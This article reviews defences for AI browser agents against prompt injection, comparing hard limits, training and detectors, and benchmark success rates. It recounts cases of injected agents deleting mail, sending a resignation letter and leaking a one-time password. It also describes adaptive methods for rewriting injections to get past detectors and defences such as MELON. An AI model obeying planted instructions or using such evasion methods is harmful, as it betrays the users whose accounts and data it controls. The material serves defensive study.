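| Is this a banking or medical site that needs the user's confirmation? | Code, using a list |
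| Is this a purchase, message or other step that needs confirmation? | Partly a model |
| Does the page contain a prompt injection? | A model |

Chrome also needs the user's permission before it signs in with a saved password, and the model has no direct access to the passwords. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", which is not a guarantee.

The first version used simpler gating that tracked only the read-writable set, so it did not fully separate reading from acting. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how often it hindered users. Parker does not report an attack success rate for any of the layers or how many ordinary tasks they interrupt. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches of these boundaries.

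Even the full design treats each site as a unit, so it can't separate the malicious email about tax documents from the rest of the mailbox. If the user's task needs the mailbox, the list of sites must include it, and Chrome then has to rely on the critic and confirmation requests.

### Labels for the parts of a page

Researchers at Microsoft and two European research institutes have tried to solve this by tracking the separate parts of a page. Their system, described in *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), uses information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s in which code labels data and restricts where it can go.

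SPIDES gives each part of a page two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" if the site's operator can vouch for the content and "untrusted" if it can't, as with a review written by a guest. The confidentiality label lists who may read the content, either everyone or only the user and certain sites. The agent's context, meaning everything the model has read so far, also has these two labels and starts as trusted and public.

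Website operators supply the labels, and the user keeps a list of the operators they trust to do so. SPIDES assumes the user has accounts only on those operators' sites. It treats everything from any other site as untrusted and public, whatever labels the site provides.

The software hides any content that would make the context's labels stricter. In symbols, it hides a piece of content if:

(I_context = trusted and I_content = untrusted) or R_context ⊄ R_content

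Here I is the integrity label, R is the set of permitted readers, and ⊄ means "is not contained in". The model receives a numbered placeholder in place of the hidden content.

For example, a user might ask the agent to book a hotel room and report what the latest guest thought of it. The hotel's site is on the user's trusted list. Its page shows a price, a guest's review with planted instructions, and the user's saved card number. The agent can read the price because it is trusted and public. It sees a placeholder for the review, which is untrusted, and another for the card number, which only the user and the hotel's site may read.

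The agent then clicks the button to book. SPIDES treats clicks, form submissions and navigation on a trusted site as potentially consequential because the user may be signed in there. It allows them without approval only if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent or the text it submits. The agent hasn't read the review, so the booking goes ahead.

For the second half of the task, the agent passes the review to a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise for the user. The planted instructions could make the summary false, but they can't make the quarantined model click or send anything. Willison proposed splitting the work this way in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern, which also partly inspired Google's critic.

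Now suppose the user wants the room only if the latest review is favourable. The agent must read the review to decide, so it has SPIDES reveal the text. The agent's context then becomes untrusted and stays that way, because its labels can only get stricter. When the agent tries to book, SPIDES stops and prompts the user. SPIDES also stops the agent if the planted instructions tell it to send an email from the user's account.

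A looser rule applies to actions that only send data, such as typing into a form without submitting it, or clicking on a site where the user has no account. SPIDES allows these if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, or if the destination is permitted to read all the data involved. Before reading the review, the agent could type the card number into any form, on the reasoning that the decision must have come from the user's request. After reading it, the agent could still type the number into the hotel's form but not into a stranger's.

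SPIDES always allows reading pages and switching tabs. It bars tools that run arbitrary code because it can't determine beforehand what the code will do.

### The MicroNet results

To test the system, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages. It includes a shop, a social network and a search engine, all with correct labels. The benchmark has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require carrying information from one site to another, and 56 attacks. Half the attacks are designed to trigger an unauthorised action and half to leak private data.

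The researchers assumed that the main model would follow any planted instructions that reached it, and didn't measure how easily each model was fooled. In 50 of the 56 attacks, if the instructions reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's decision with the attacker's chosen actions. The other six attacks planted false information instead of instructions, and the models chose their own responses.

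SPIDES blocked every attack with all five models across five runs of the benchmark. The table compares an agent with no defence, SPIDES, and SOPGuard, an earlier system that extends the same-origin policy to agents by asking the user before data moves between sites. The overall rates are averages calculated from the published results for each kind of task and attack.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence (%) | Tasks completed, SPIDES (%) | Attacks that succeeded, no defence (%) | Attacks that succeeded, SOPGuard (%) |
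|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1 | 86.1 | 95.7 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2 | 77.2 | 95.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9 | 82.2 | 92.5 | 73.2 |

Three of the models completed 5 to 11 percentage points fewer tasks with SPIDES than without it, but Claude Opus 5.5 completed more. Anthropic's safety software had refused some tasks when it detected login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding the login details from the main model.

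SOPGuard did poorly because many harmful actions never cross from one site to another. In one attack, a planted message on a social network got the agent to copy a private recovery email address into the user's public profile. The address and the profile were on the same site, so SOPGuard didn't ask for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES stopped all 25. Even if the agent had read the message and typed the address into the profile, it would have needed approval to click the button that saved the change.

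SOPGuard also interrupted harmless work. One task was to check a discount on speakers by looking up the regular price on another site, which meant sending the product's name to that site. SOPGuard prompted for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES did so in four. This is good evidence against Trail of Bits' recommendation to make the same-origin policy the main rule for agents.

Hiding untrusted text isn't enough either. UCM, another earlier system, hides the text from the agent but lets a quarantined model pass back a simple value, such as a number, for the agent to act on. It blocked all 50 attacks with planted instructions, but 43 to 63 per cent of attempts with false information succeeded, depending on the model, because the agent acted on the value without further checks.

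In the tests where no attack succeeded against SPIDES, the researchers assumed that the user approved every request in ordinary tasks and refused every request that an attacker had influenced. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. Anthropic's testers would have let some attacks through, since most of them failed to refuse a dangerous command. Masking should still stop many attacks before the user has to decide.

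The labels are a bigger obstacle. The researchers labeled their own test sites, while real operators would have to add labels to their pages and keep them correct. Zverev and colleagues compare this with the labels that sites already provide for screen readers, which they don't consider a significant burden for most operators. But an operator gets little immediate benefit from marking the reviews on its site as untrusted, and a labeling error could leave private data unprotected.

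SPIDES also can't always distinguish between recipients on the same site. If a colleague and an attacker use the same mail provider, they look like the same destination, so the data rule could allow text meant for the colleague to go to the attacker. The version in the study works only with text outlines of pages, so an agent that relies on screenshots would need something else. Using a second model roughly doubled the estimated cost per task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

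### Stopping data from leaving

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a simpler hard limit that closes the routes by which private data could leave, however the model obtained it. OpenAI announced it in February for certain organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026).

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored. Opening a live page sends a request to the site, and a deceived model could put private data in that request. Reading a stored copy sends no request outside OpenAI's network. For similar reasons, ChatGPT can't display images from the web, and users can't allow code written in Canvas, its workspace for writing and programming, to use the network.

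OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that planted instructions can still appear in a stored page or an uploaded file and make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. The mode also doesn't affect memory or the training settings.

Lockdown Mode greatly reduces what ChatGPT can do. It turns off agent mode and deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources. ChatGPT could still compare hotels using stored pages, whose prices might be out of date, but it couldn't book one. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode and recommends it for people with unusually sensitive work, such as executives at prominent organisations.

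Users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. This makes it more convenient, but they may turn it off for the very task that exposes them, such as booking a room. On company accounts, administrators choose which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write or send anything if an attacker might see the result. A read-only app is less risky, but it can still supply the data that another app leaks.

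Lockdown Mode also doesn't restrict network access in Codex, the agent behind OpenAI's Chrome extension. The help page doesn't mention the extension, so the mode may not protect users there.

OpenAI has a narrower check that leaves live browsing on. A web page's address can carry data, such as the user's email address, which the site's owner can read in the site's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT automatically opens only addresses that a separate web crawler has already found. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it found is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If an address isn't in the crawler's index, the software directs the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

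This check restricts the user much less than Lockdown Mode does. Most public articles should pass it, but a private document or an order-tracking page probably won't and may produce a warning. Atlas used the same protection for navigation and bookmarks.

The guarantee covers only the URL. In the Comet attack, the agent posted the user's email address and one-time password in a reply on a Reddit page that was already public, and a URL check wouldn't have stopped that post. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that small amounts of data could still leak, and that OpenAI's own developers might leave the check out of a product because they don't know about it.

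### Files, downloads and code

A deceived browser agent with access to local files can threaten the whole computer. At Black Hat, Bargury demonstrated an attack that took over a PC through Comet, which worked because Comet could read and change local files. Perplexity has since fixed the flaw. The same researchers couldn't get Chrome's agent to interfere with local files.

A complete ban on file access would also stop the agent from attaching a CV to a job application or saving an invoice. Lockdown Mode instead stops ChatGPT from downloading files to analyse but lets it work on files the user uploads. The user has to choose each file, which is more work but prevents planted text from making the agent choose one. OpenAI's newer desktop browser can download files, which is more convenient but exposes users to some of the risk.

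### Lists of permitted and forbidden sites

An allow-list lets the agent open only the sites on it, while a block-list lets the agent open any site not on it. Software checks each address against the list, so a site stays blocked even if the model is deceived into trusting it. A block-list suits a user who wants to keep the agent off their bank's site, but it can't include an attacker's site that nobody has identified yet. An allow-list blocks unknown sites, but it also blocks any useful site that somebody forgot to add.

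Codex, for instance, lets a developer list the sites it may reach and limit the kinds of web request it may make. An allow-list like this works well for programming, because looking up documentation requires only a few sites. It would also suit an agent that files expense claims in one company system, but someone using an agent to plan a holiday would have to extend the list constantly.

OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many legitimate sites have links that forward the visitor elsewhere, so the software has to check the final destination as well as the first address. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. A list also can't keep out text that strangers post on a permitted site such as Reddit.

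### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

The most complete hard limit an organisation can set is to keep AI browsers off its computers. In a December 2025 report, Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts of the technology advisory firm Gartner wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*.

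Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists reasons for the pause besides prompt injection, including the loss of company data to the provider's servers, passwords typed into phishing sites, and agents that book the wrong flights. Employees might also have an agent complete their security training for them. Gartner complained that the default settings put convenience ahead of security. It didn't expect anyone to eliminate all the risks, and said cautious organisations might need to block the browsers for longer.

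Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called a ban on AI browsers futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies. In *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?* (Alger, 2025), Randolph Barr of the security company Cequence warned that employees try such tools at home first and then bring the habit to work through personal devices. A block on company computers doesn't reach those devices, but it does protect whatever is accessible only from company computers.

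Javvad Malik of the training company KnowBe4 argued in Infosecurity Magazine that bans rarely last and that companies should instead assess the AI service behind each browser. Gartner also recommends such assessments, but Will Tran of the security vendor Spin.AI told TechNewsWorld that they are extremely difficult in practice because providers don't let customers inspect how their models work. A customer can more easily test whether a site restriction holds than whether a model will resist deception. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser security, recommended limiting the sites an AI browser can reach, controlling what data leaves and scanning downloads, but said that filtering addresses alone wouldn't be enough.

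A ban on AI browsers has also become harder to define. Thurrott's *Gartner* reports that Gartner identifies them by two features, one of which is a sidebar that can summarise the page in a tab. Edge and Chrome now have assistants that summarise pages and agents that act on them. A company that already uses either browser would have to switch off those features rather than remove the browser.

Gartner's advice was always temporary. In January, Xu (2026) wrote in *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* that organisations should block the browsers until the technology became safer and more reliable, then try them out. The English version, Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, suggests running trials with people who understand AI well and on tasks with no sensitive data. It also recommends starting with suppliers the organisation already trusts, and names Edge as an attractive option for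 companies that keep their data in Microsoft 365 if Microsoft adds more agent functions, which it has since done.

In February, Mirolyubov and Watts also worked on Gartner's guide to secure enterprise browsers, which let a company apply its own security rules to employees' web use. An extract from Palo Alto Networks, which sells such a product, predicts that 30 per cent of enterprises will use these browsers by 2029 to better control browser extensions. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer their agents as Chrome extensions, so blocking only new browsers would leave those agents available.

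## How are the models trained to ignore planted instructions?

Training aims to make the model harder to deceive, while hard limits restrict what it can do once deceived. For example, an agent comparing hotels should be able to read planted instructions in a review and ignore them. Training matters most when a limit can't block the threat without also blocking the task, as when the user wants a summary of a mailbox that contains a malicious email.

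### A cycle of attacks and retraining

Developers call the method adversarial training. They look for planted text that gets the current model to follow an attacker's instructions, train the model on those cases until it keeps to the user's request, and release the new version. They then search again, because the new version will have other weaknesses.

Anthropic said in November 2025 that it trains Claude with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Claude reads simulated web content with planted instructions and earns a reward when it identifies the instructions and refuses to follow them. The company keeps a growing library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works on a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models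 and detectors.

The reward also has to depend on whether the model completes the user's task. A model rewarded only for refusing planted instructions could learn to ignore every instruction on a page, including the hotel's request to enter the dates.

In symbols, the developer wants to solve:

min_θ E_t [ max_{a ∈ A} L(θ, t, a) ]

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, t is a user's task, and a is a text from A, the set of everything an attacker could plant. L is a penalty that grows when the agent follows the planted text or abandons the task. The goal is to find the θ that minimizes the average penalty over all tasks (E_t) when each task is paired with the most damaging text in A.

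Developers can't try every text an attacker might plant, so they train the model on the worst attacks they have found. Worse ones may exist, which would make the model look safer than it is. A better search for attacks reduces this error but can't prove that it is gone.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

To search for attacks more thoroughly, OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in Atlas. The company said in December 2025 that the attacker writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act if it came across the text. The attacker uses the record to revise the text and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning then makes the behavior that led to successful attacks more likely.

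The record of the agent's reasoning and actions is more useful than knowing only whether the attack worked. Suppose the planted instructions call for a bank transfer that takes ten steps. An agent that stops at the ninth step and one that ignores the instructions from the start have both resisted, but the first came much closer to failing, and its reasoning may show why it stopped. OpenAI doesn't disclose this reasoning to outside users, so its own attacker has an advantage over criminals. The company also knows how its defences work and can use a great deal of computing power to search for attacks.

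OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because harmful tasks such as sending money take many steps, and it may not be clear until the end whether the attack has worked. OpenAI says most earlier automated testing found simpler failures, such as an agent producing a particular phrase or making one unwanted tool call. The new attacker could steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and it also found strategies that hadn't come up in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

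One of the attacks it found was the malicious email that got the agent to send a resignation letter instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI had already given all Atlas users a newly trained version of the agent by the time it published this demonstration. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that the updated agent detected the planted instructions and flagged them to the user.

The demonstration suggests that OpenAI can fix an attack once it knows about it. But OpenAI's post gives no success rate from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how many similar attacks still worked. The post also omits how many attacks the search found and the resources needed to find them. OpenAI disclosed more in January 2025, when it reported how often attacks worked on Operator with and without its protections.

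An automated attacker is also limited to the tasks and goals its developers give it. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at discovering creative attacks. But OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies that the company's human testers had missed, so each method can probably find some attacks that the other misses.

### Anthropic's figures since 2025

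Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, reports a test of its browser agent on 123 cases covering 29 scenarios, all in an autonomous mode in which the agent asked for approval less often. Attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. In one successful attack, before the safeguards, Claude read a malicious email and deleted the user's messages without asking for confirmation. Willison called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such an agent should be released without fully reliable protection.

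The same announcement also gave results for a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, on which the new safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7 per cent to zero. This is weak evidence of protection against other attacks, given the 11.2 per cent success rate on the wider test.

This table compares Anthropic's main browser tests. The July 2026 figures come from Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 5. They are for models using extended thinking, which means the models reason at length before acting.

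| Published | Model | Attacks | Success without safeguards (%) | Success with safeguards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 test cases | 23.6 | 11.2 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Professional testers' attacks, 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios | 31.5 | 0.08 |
| July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Same as Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 0 |
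| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Same as Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0 |
| July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Same as Opus 4.8 | 0.93 | 0 |

The safeguards in the July tests were the content detector and the check on proposed actions. Anthropic ran the tests in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, which always uses at least the detector. The figures without safeguards therefore measure the model alone, a setup no customer uses.

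Opus 4.8 may have been easier to fool than the older Opus 4.5. The professional testers' attacks had a 17.6 per cent success rate against Opus 4.5, lower than against Opus 4.8, but the two figures come from tests with different settings. Opus 5's rate was about an eighth of Opus 4.8's.

Anthropic retired its original browser test because none of the attacks in it still worked on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without safeguards. If it had kept only that test, it could have reported a perfect score for Opus 5 without safeguards, even though stronger attacks still succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time.

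That 3.7 per cent is an average over very different scenarios. Attacks succeeded in only 11 of the 129, but in those they worked on about 43 per cent of attempts, so an attacker who finds such a scenario may need only two or three tries. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 40 scenarios.

With safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls this a big deal, and it is a strong result. But even if the 1,290 attempts were independent and representative of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.23 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Attempts within one scenario are probably similar, and counting each scenario as a single trial raises that limit to about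 2.3 per cent. Neither calculation covers kinds of attack that the testers didn't include.

It's also unclear how much anyone revised the attacks in response to Opus 5 and its safeguards. Anthropic describes the test as adaptive, but also says the environments already contain the attacks. Anthropic checked by hand the 0.3 per cent of attacks that got past the same safeguards on Fable 5, and says they were all in low-severity scenarios.

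Anthropic says on its help page that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeed less than 0.08 per cent of the time in internal tests that combine "known effective attack techniques". One success in 1,290 attempts would be 0.078 per cent, so this is probably the same result as in the table. No test of known techniques can measure the chance of an attack succeeding in everyday use, though a user could easily read the figure that way.

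Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reported that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warned that it was more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

### Why figures from different developers can't be ranked

OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 a single robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Higher scores are better. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, 3.7 per cent succeeded. Opus 5 without safeguards had the same rate in Anthropic's browser test, but the match is a coincidence because OpenAI's score covers known attacks on one kind of system, while Anthropic's figure covers professional testers' attacks in 129 browser environments.

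VentureBeat found that Google discusses prompt injection in its Gemini 3 documentation but gives no success rate for attacks there. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published one for its agent in Edge either. Their agents may be as resistant as Anthropic's, but customers have no published figures to compare.

A company could truthfully advertise very different attack success rates from the same test, depending on how many attempts it counts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100.

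A model's resistance in one kind of task also does not reliably predict its resistance in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. The success rate against Mythos 5 was 0.45 per cent in Anthropic's coding test and 29.7 per cent in the browser test.

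Developers also have to decide which attempts to count. Anthropic's figures for the Chrome extension leave out attacks that the model never encountered. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 says the prompt injection tests included the product's fallback, which can have Opus 4.8 answer when a classifier blocks a request. The result therefore partly measures an older model. This is a reasonable test of what users get, but it makes Fable 5.1 harder to compare with a model tested alone.

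The closest thing to a common test is a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several developers. It has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which involve coding, other software tools and operating a computer. Anthropic reported that an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent against Opus 5, 5.9 per cent against Sonnet 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

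This is better evidence than separate company tests, but Anthropic ran the comparison and also trains Claude on attacks from outside testers, so the benchmark may have favored its models. But Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while its rivals' public services may have had some. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, so Anthropic doesn't treat that model's result as directly comparable. The tenfold gap suggests that these attacks fooled Opus 5 much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the companies' browsers also differ in their permissions, detectors and hard limits. Rankings vary by test even among Anthropic's own models, since Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser test and worse here.

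### Attacks found after release

Developers also have to respond to attacks they didn't find before release. When OpenAI launched Atlas, Stuckey said the company had built rapid-response systems to detect and block attack campaigns, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI later said it looks for signs of attacks across its services, imitates the techniques in its own tests, and uses the results to improve its defences.

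OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitors, the safety instructions it gives the model and other safeguards, none of which requires a new model. These fixes could shorten the time during which an attack works, but they can't help people whose agents have already encountered it. The company also has to notice the attack. Most people would soon discover that their agent had resigned from their job on their behalf, but they might never learn that it had leaked a document or recommended a worse hotel.

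Some developers pay outsiders to find attacks before criminals use them. Google offers rewards for breaching the boundaries around Chrome's agent, and VentureBeat reports that Anthropic ran a one-week bug bounty in which testers tried to break one of its models live. Testers in a live bounty can revise their attacks against the current model, whereas the automated attacker in Anthropic's coding test had practised on earlier models before it faced Opus 5.

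Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the system card, so the card couldn't include results for customers to read at launch. Criminals also have more time to find attacks than testers do in a week-long bounty.

### Does the cycle make attacks more expensive?

OpenAI says that combining its attacker with new research and other security measures can make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". It hasn't published any costs, but the number of attempts an attack takes gives a rough idea of them.

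In Anthropic's coding test, the automated attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Without safeguards, it succeeded on 7.03 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56 per cent against Opus 5. But the number of scenarios it could break with repeated attempts fell by less than half, from 23 to 13. Anthropic's detectors reduced the number for Opus 5 to four.

Anthropic points out that its tests give attackers advantages they usually lack. Real attackers don't know exactly how the target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker can subscribe to a commercial AI browser, practise on their own account, and then use only the attack that worked. The target's task and settings may still differ from the ones the attacker practised on.

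The cost of finding an attack also matters less if the attack works on many people. Anthropic warns that one piece of text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. Suppose an attack costs £10,000 to find and works on one in 100 agents. If 100,000 agents read the page, the attacker gets 1,000 victims at £10 each. If training makes the search ten times as expensive, each victim costs £100. That may deter someone promoting a hotel, but not someone emptying bank accounts. If the developer also blocks the attack after 10,000 agents have read the page, the cost rises to £1,000 per victim. Retraining and rapid response can therefore reinforce each other, even when neither stops every attack.

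Better models could make attacks easier again. OpenAI says its automated attacker becomes more capable as the models improve, and the same should be true of automated attackers that criminals build. Given Anthropic's results, training has plausibly made familiar attacks harder, but a new kind of attack could be easy until developers find it and train against it.

OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and expects to work on it for years. But it hopes users will eventually trust an agent as they would a very capable colleague who understands security. Unlike human colleagues, though, many agents are copies of the same model, so a text that fools one has a good chance of fooling many others.

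Further testing can't rule out that an attack nobody has tried might work. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to focus on reducing the impact of attacks instead of trying to eliminate them, according to Tech Digest. For someone using an agent to find a hotel, that would mean keeping it signed out of their bank, even if the agent's published attack success rate is zero.

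## Do the defences hold against attackers who adapt to them?

Many of the results described so far come from attacks that testers wrote in advance and never changed. If the instructions planted in a hotel review fail, a real attacker can work out why, rewrite the review and try again. An adaptive attack is one revised based on how the defence or the agent responded to earlier attempts. Defences that score well against fixed attacks often do badly against adaptive ones.

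### Why a fixed test overstates protection

A fixed test measures how often the attacks on a particular list succeed. An attacker needs only one text that works, even if most others fail.

A fixed test measures the share of attacks on a list that succeed during a given task. An attacker with unlimited time succeeds if any text they could plant works, so their success rate can't be lower than the list's average and may be far higher. If a defence stops 99 of the 100 attacks on a list, its attack success rate is 1 per cent, but an attacker who finds the hundredth can keep using it.

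Published attacks usually worked on some earlier model, and the developers of a new defence may have trained or tuned it on those attacks or similar ones. A low success rate in a test that uses published attacks might then show only that the defence recognises them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of these were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. When the team tailored its attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90 per cent for most of them.

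Each attack repeatedly proposed texts, tried them, scored the results and used the scores to write better ones. In one version, the researchers trained a language model with reinforcement learning to write the texts. In another, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising candidates. A third used information from inside the target model to calculate which changes to the text would help most. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

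Two of the defences change the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's request. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, from 2 to 96 per cent.

Detectors did little better. The automated search beat three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent. Many of the successful texts didn't look harmful out of context, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many more harmless ones. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

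Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's real request. If the agent takes the same action again, MELON flags it, because the instruction probably came from the page. An automated attacker succeeded 95 per cent of the time when it knew exactly how MELON worked and 76 per cent of the time when it knew nothing about it, so keeping the design secret would not have stopped most attacks.

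On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. One person might not have managed this alone, but a popular AI browser could attract more than 500 attackers.

These results don't carry over directly to AI browsers. The researchers tested defences on benchmarks, not in finished products, and two of the 12 mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave. Meta SecAlign's developers trained it on attacks prepared in advance, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep searching for new attacks and retraining their models, which should work better. All 12 defences depend on how some model behaves and none is a hard limit, so the results don't show that hard limits would fail in the same way.

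The researchers also used a lot of computing power, and some of their attacks relied on the detector's own confidence scores. They were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. That standard is reasonable for a bank, but an attacker trying to promote a hotel might give up much sooner.

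### Up to 64 attempts against seven agents

A newer test is closer to everyday browsing. Chen and colleagues used the attacks in *BrowseSafe++*, most of them from live websites, as starting points for an automated attacker called BrowseSafe-Adapt.

Each case has a web page, a user's task and an attacker's goal. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment with its own tools, files, messages and invented private data. BrowseSafe-Adapt first tries the original injection. If that fails, the software lists which parts of the attacker's goal weren't met, and a language model examines the agent's run to find out why. Another model then rewrites the injection. This model can change the injection's wording, formatting or position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.

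The software resets the sandbox before each attempt so that changes left by one attempt don't affect the next. It also groups earlier attempts by strategy and periodically restarts from the original injection and the best versions so far, because an attacker that only refines its latest idea can get stuck.

The researchers tested each of seven agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task. The table shows the share of tasks on which an attack succeeded. Adapted attacks counted as successful on a task if at least one of the attempts worked.

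| Model running the agent | Unchanged injection (%) | Adapted, goal is to change the answer (%) | Adapted, goal is to change files, messages or accounts (%) | Adapted, all goals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 40.57 | 7.90 | 30.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 81.43 | 28.52 | 65.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 86.00 | 59.45 | 78.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 96.86 | 83.51 | 92.87 |
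| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00 | 98.00 | 82.13 | 93.55 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93 | 96.86 | 90.03 | 95.02 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 97.00 | 91.41 | 95.41 |

The unchanged injections made all seven agents look fairly safe and gave a misleading ranking. GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate at first, about a quarter of Sonnet 5's, but after adaptation its rate was more than twice Sonnet 5's. Kimi K2 started almost level with GPT-5.5 and ended with the highest rate. A customer who chose a model by its resistance to known attacks could easily have picked one that was more vulnerable to adapted attacks.

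The agents also shared weaknesses. Attacks succeeded against all seven on 284 tasks, even though the software had searched for an attack on each agent separately. Sonnet 5 failed on 314 tasks, so about 90% of its failures were on tasks where every other agent failed too. Switching to another of these models would have done little to protect a user on those tasks.

### Changing an answer and changing an account

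The table separates two kinds of adapted attack with very different consequences. In the first, the attacker only wants to change what the agent tells the user, for example by getting it to recommend a particular hotel. In the second, the attacker wants the agent to change something such as a file, message or account setting.

When the attacker's goal was a false answer, Sonnet 5 gave that answer on 40.57 per cent of tasks. When the goal was a change, it made the change on only 7.90 per cent (23 of 291 tasks, inferred from the published rates). All the other agents also resisted changes better than false answers, though Kimi K2 did so only slightly.

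The test doesn't establish why. One plausible explanation is that an agent comparing hotels has to write an answer anyway, so the attacker only needs to influence its content. Sending an email has nothing to do with comparing hotels, so the model may recognise it as suspicious more easily, and developers have more reason to train against it.

This difference matters because logged-out mode and confirmation requests are much less effective against false answers than against unwanted actions. For example, if the agent gives the user a fraudster's telephone number as the bank's, the user may call it and hand over the details that the agent couldn't access.

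Each agent's overall rate depends on the mix of goals. About 700 of the 1,024 tasks concerned only the agent's answer. With more attacks on accounts, Sonnet 5's overall rate would have been well below 30.66 per cent, even if the model were no harder to fool.

### What a detector adds

Chen and colleagues also repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, blocking the pages it flagged. They kept the tasks and search method the same, so the comparison shows fairly directly what monitoring added.

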